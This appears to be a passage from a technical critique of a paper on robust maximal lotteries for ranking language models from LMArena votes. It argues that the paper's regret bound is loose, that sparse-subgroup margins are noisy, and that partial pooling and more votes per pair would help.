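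### What the regret theorem proves

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 - δ, the robust lottery computed with the sample-size rule's radius has a regret of at most 4 × rho under the true weights. On LMArena, this bound is a margin of about 0.098, or 4.9 percentage points of win rate.

The paper presents the theorem as a remedy for the ordinary maximal lottery, which may do badly if the estimated weights are wrong. But a short argument, not in the paper, limits the ordinary lottery's regret to half the theorem's bound. A guarantee changes by at most the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, so the ordinary maximal lottery for the estimated weights guarantees at least -2 × rho throughout the plausible set. The robust lottery has the highest worst-case score, so it also guarantees at least -2 × rho. If the true weights are in the plausible set, each lottery's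 regret is therefore at most 2 × rho.

Both lotteries thus have the same bound, about 2.4 percentage points of win rate on LMArena. Khalaf and colleagues get a bound twice as large because they compare the robust lottery with the maximal lottery for the true weights. The true weights may lie at one edge of the plausible set and the worst-case weights at the opposite edge, up to 4 × rho away.

The sharper limit on sampling error, under which the absolute errors sum to at most rho, lowers the ordinary lottery's bound to rho, or 1.2 percentage points. The robust lottery has the same bound if the organiser also halves its radius.

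These are upper limits, and either lottery may do better in practice. The theorem shows that the robust lottery is safe against sampling error, but not that it is safer than the ordinary one. The possibility of larger shifts, such as changes in who uses ChatGPT, is the stronger reason to hedge.

### Noise in the subgroup margins

The theorem also assumes that the organiser knows each subgroup's margins exactly and has to estimate only the weights. On LMArena, the margins are much less certain than the weights. When opinion is evenly divided, the standard error of a margin estimated from n votes is 1/√n. For Gemini 2.0 Flash against the thinking version of Opus 4, the most disputed pair that Khalaf and colleagues report, the figures are:

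| Language | Votes on this pair | Standard error of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| English | 54 | 0.14 |
| Polish | 17 | 0.24 |
| Russian | 10 | 0.32 |
| Chinese | 5 | 0.45 |

By comparison, the largest error in the weights that the sample-size rule allows would change a margin by at most 0.049. If opinion were evenly split, the five Chinese votes would still be unanimous one time in sixteen.

In four of the five most disputed pairs, English voters prefer one model and voters in the other three languages prefer the other. If all the models were equally good in every language, this pattern would appear by chance in about one pair in eight, or roughly 32 of the 253 pairs. Some models really are better than others, so the number of accidental reversals must be lower, but one would expect to find them among the most disputed pairs.

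A large radius makes this noise matter more. In the pooled data, Chinese votes have a weight of 0.069, so an error of 0.45 in a Chinese margin changes the pooled margin by only 0.03. At a radius of one, the full error can affect the guarantee. Hedging against errors in the weights therefore makes the lottery depend more on the margins the organiser knows least about.

A plausible set can also include uncertainty about the margins. Allowing each margin to be wrong by two standard errors would not help much here, because with five votes that is almost 0.9 in each direction, and nearly any result would be plausible.

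Better estimates are more useful. Khalaf and colleagues add an imaginary vote to each side, which multiplies the margin by n/(n + 2), where n is the number of real votes. The margin of a three-to-two result falls from 0.20 to 0.14, and that of a five-to-nil result from 1 to 0.71. This moderates extreme results but never changes which model leads, so it cannot remove an accidental reversal.

Partial pooling can. It moves each subgroup's estimate towards the average for the whole population, and moves it further when the subgroup has few votes. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for margins is approximately:

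estimate = λ × subgroup margin + (1 - λ) × overall margin, where λ = n / (n + 1/τ²)

Here τ is the typical difference between a subgroup's true margin and the overall one. If τ is 0.2, a subgroup with 5 votes has a λ of 0.17, and one with 54 votes has a λ of 0.68. Suppose the overall margin is -0.10 and five Chinese voters split three to two the other way, a margin of 0.20. Their pooled estimate is 0.17 × 0.20 - 0.83 × 0.10 = -0.05, which has the same sign as the overall margin.

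Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a drug works better for some patients than for others. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that readers of clinical trials tend to over-interpret extreme results in small subgroups. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) recommends partial pooling because estimating each subgroup separately can exaggerate the differences between them.

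Petrova and colleagues pooled their estimates in this way. They needed to because they collected only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per demographic group across the 378 possible pairs of 28 models, an average of five to seven per pair. They also assumed that each model has a single strength score within a group, which leaves far fewer numbers to estimate but rules out majority cycles within that group.

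Pooling can disadvantage the people hedging is supposed to protect. If Chinese speakers do disagree with everyone else, their estimated margins will stay close to the majority's until they have cast enough votes. Collecting more votes where they matter would fix this. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 100 votes per pair. Covering all 253 pairs would therefore take 25,300 votes in each language, about ten times as many as Chinese speakers cast. For a shortlist of eight strong models, with 28 pairs, 2,800 votes would be enough.
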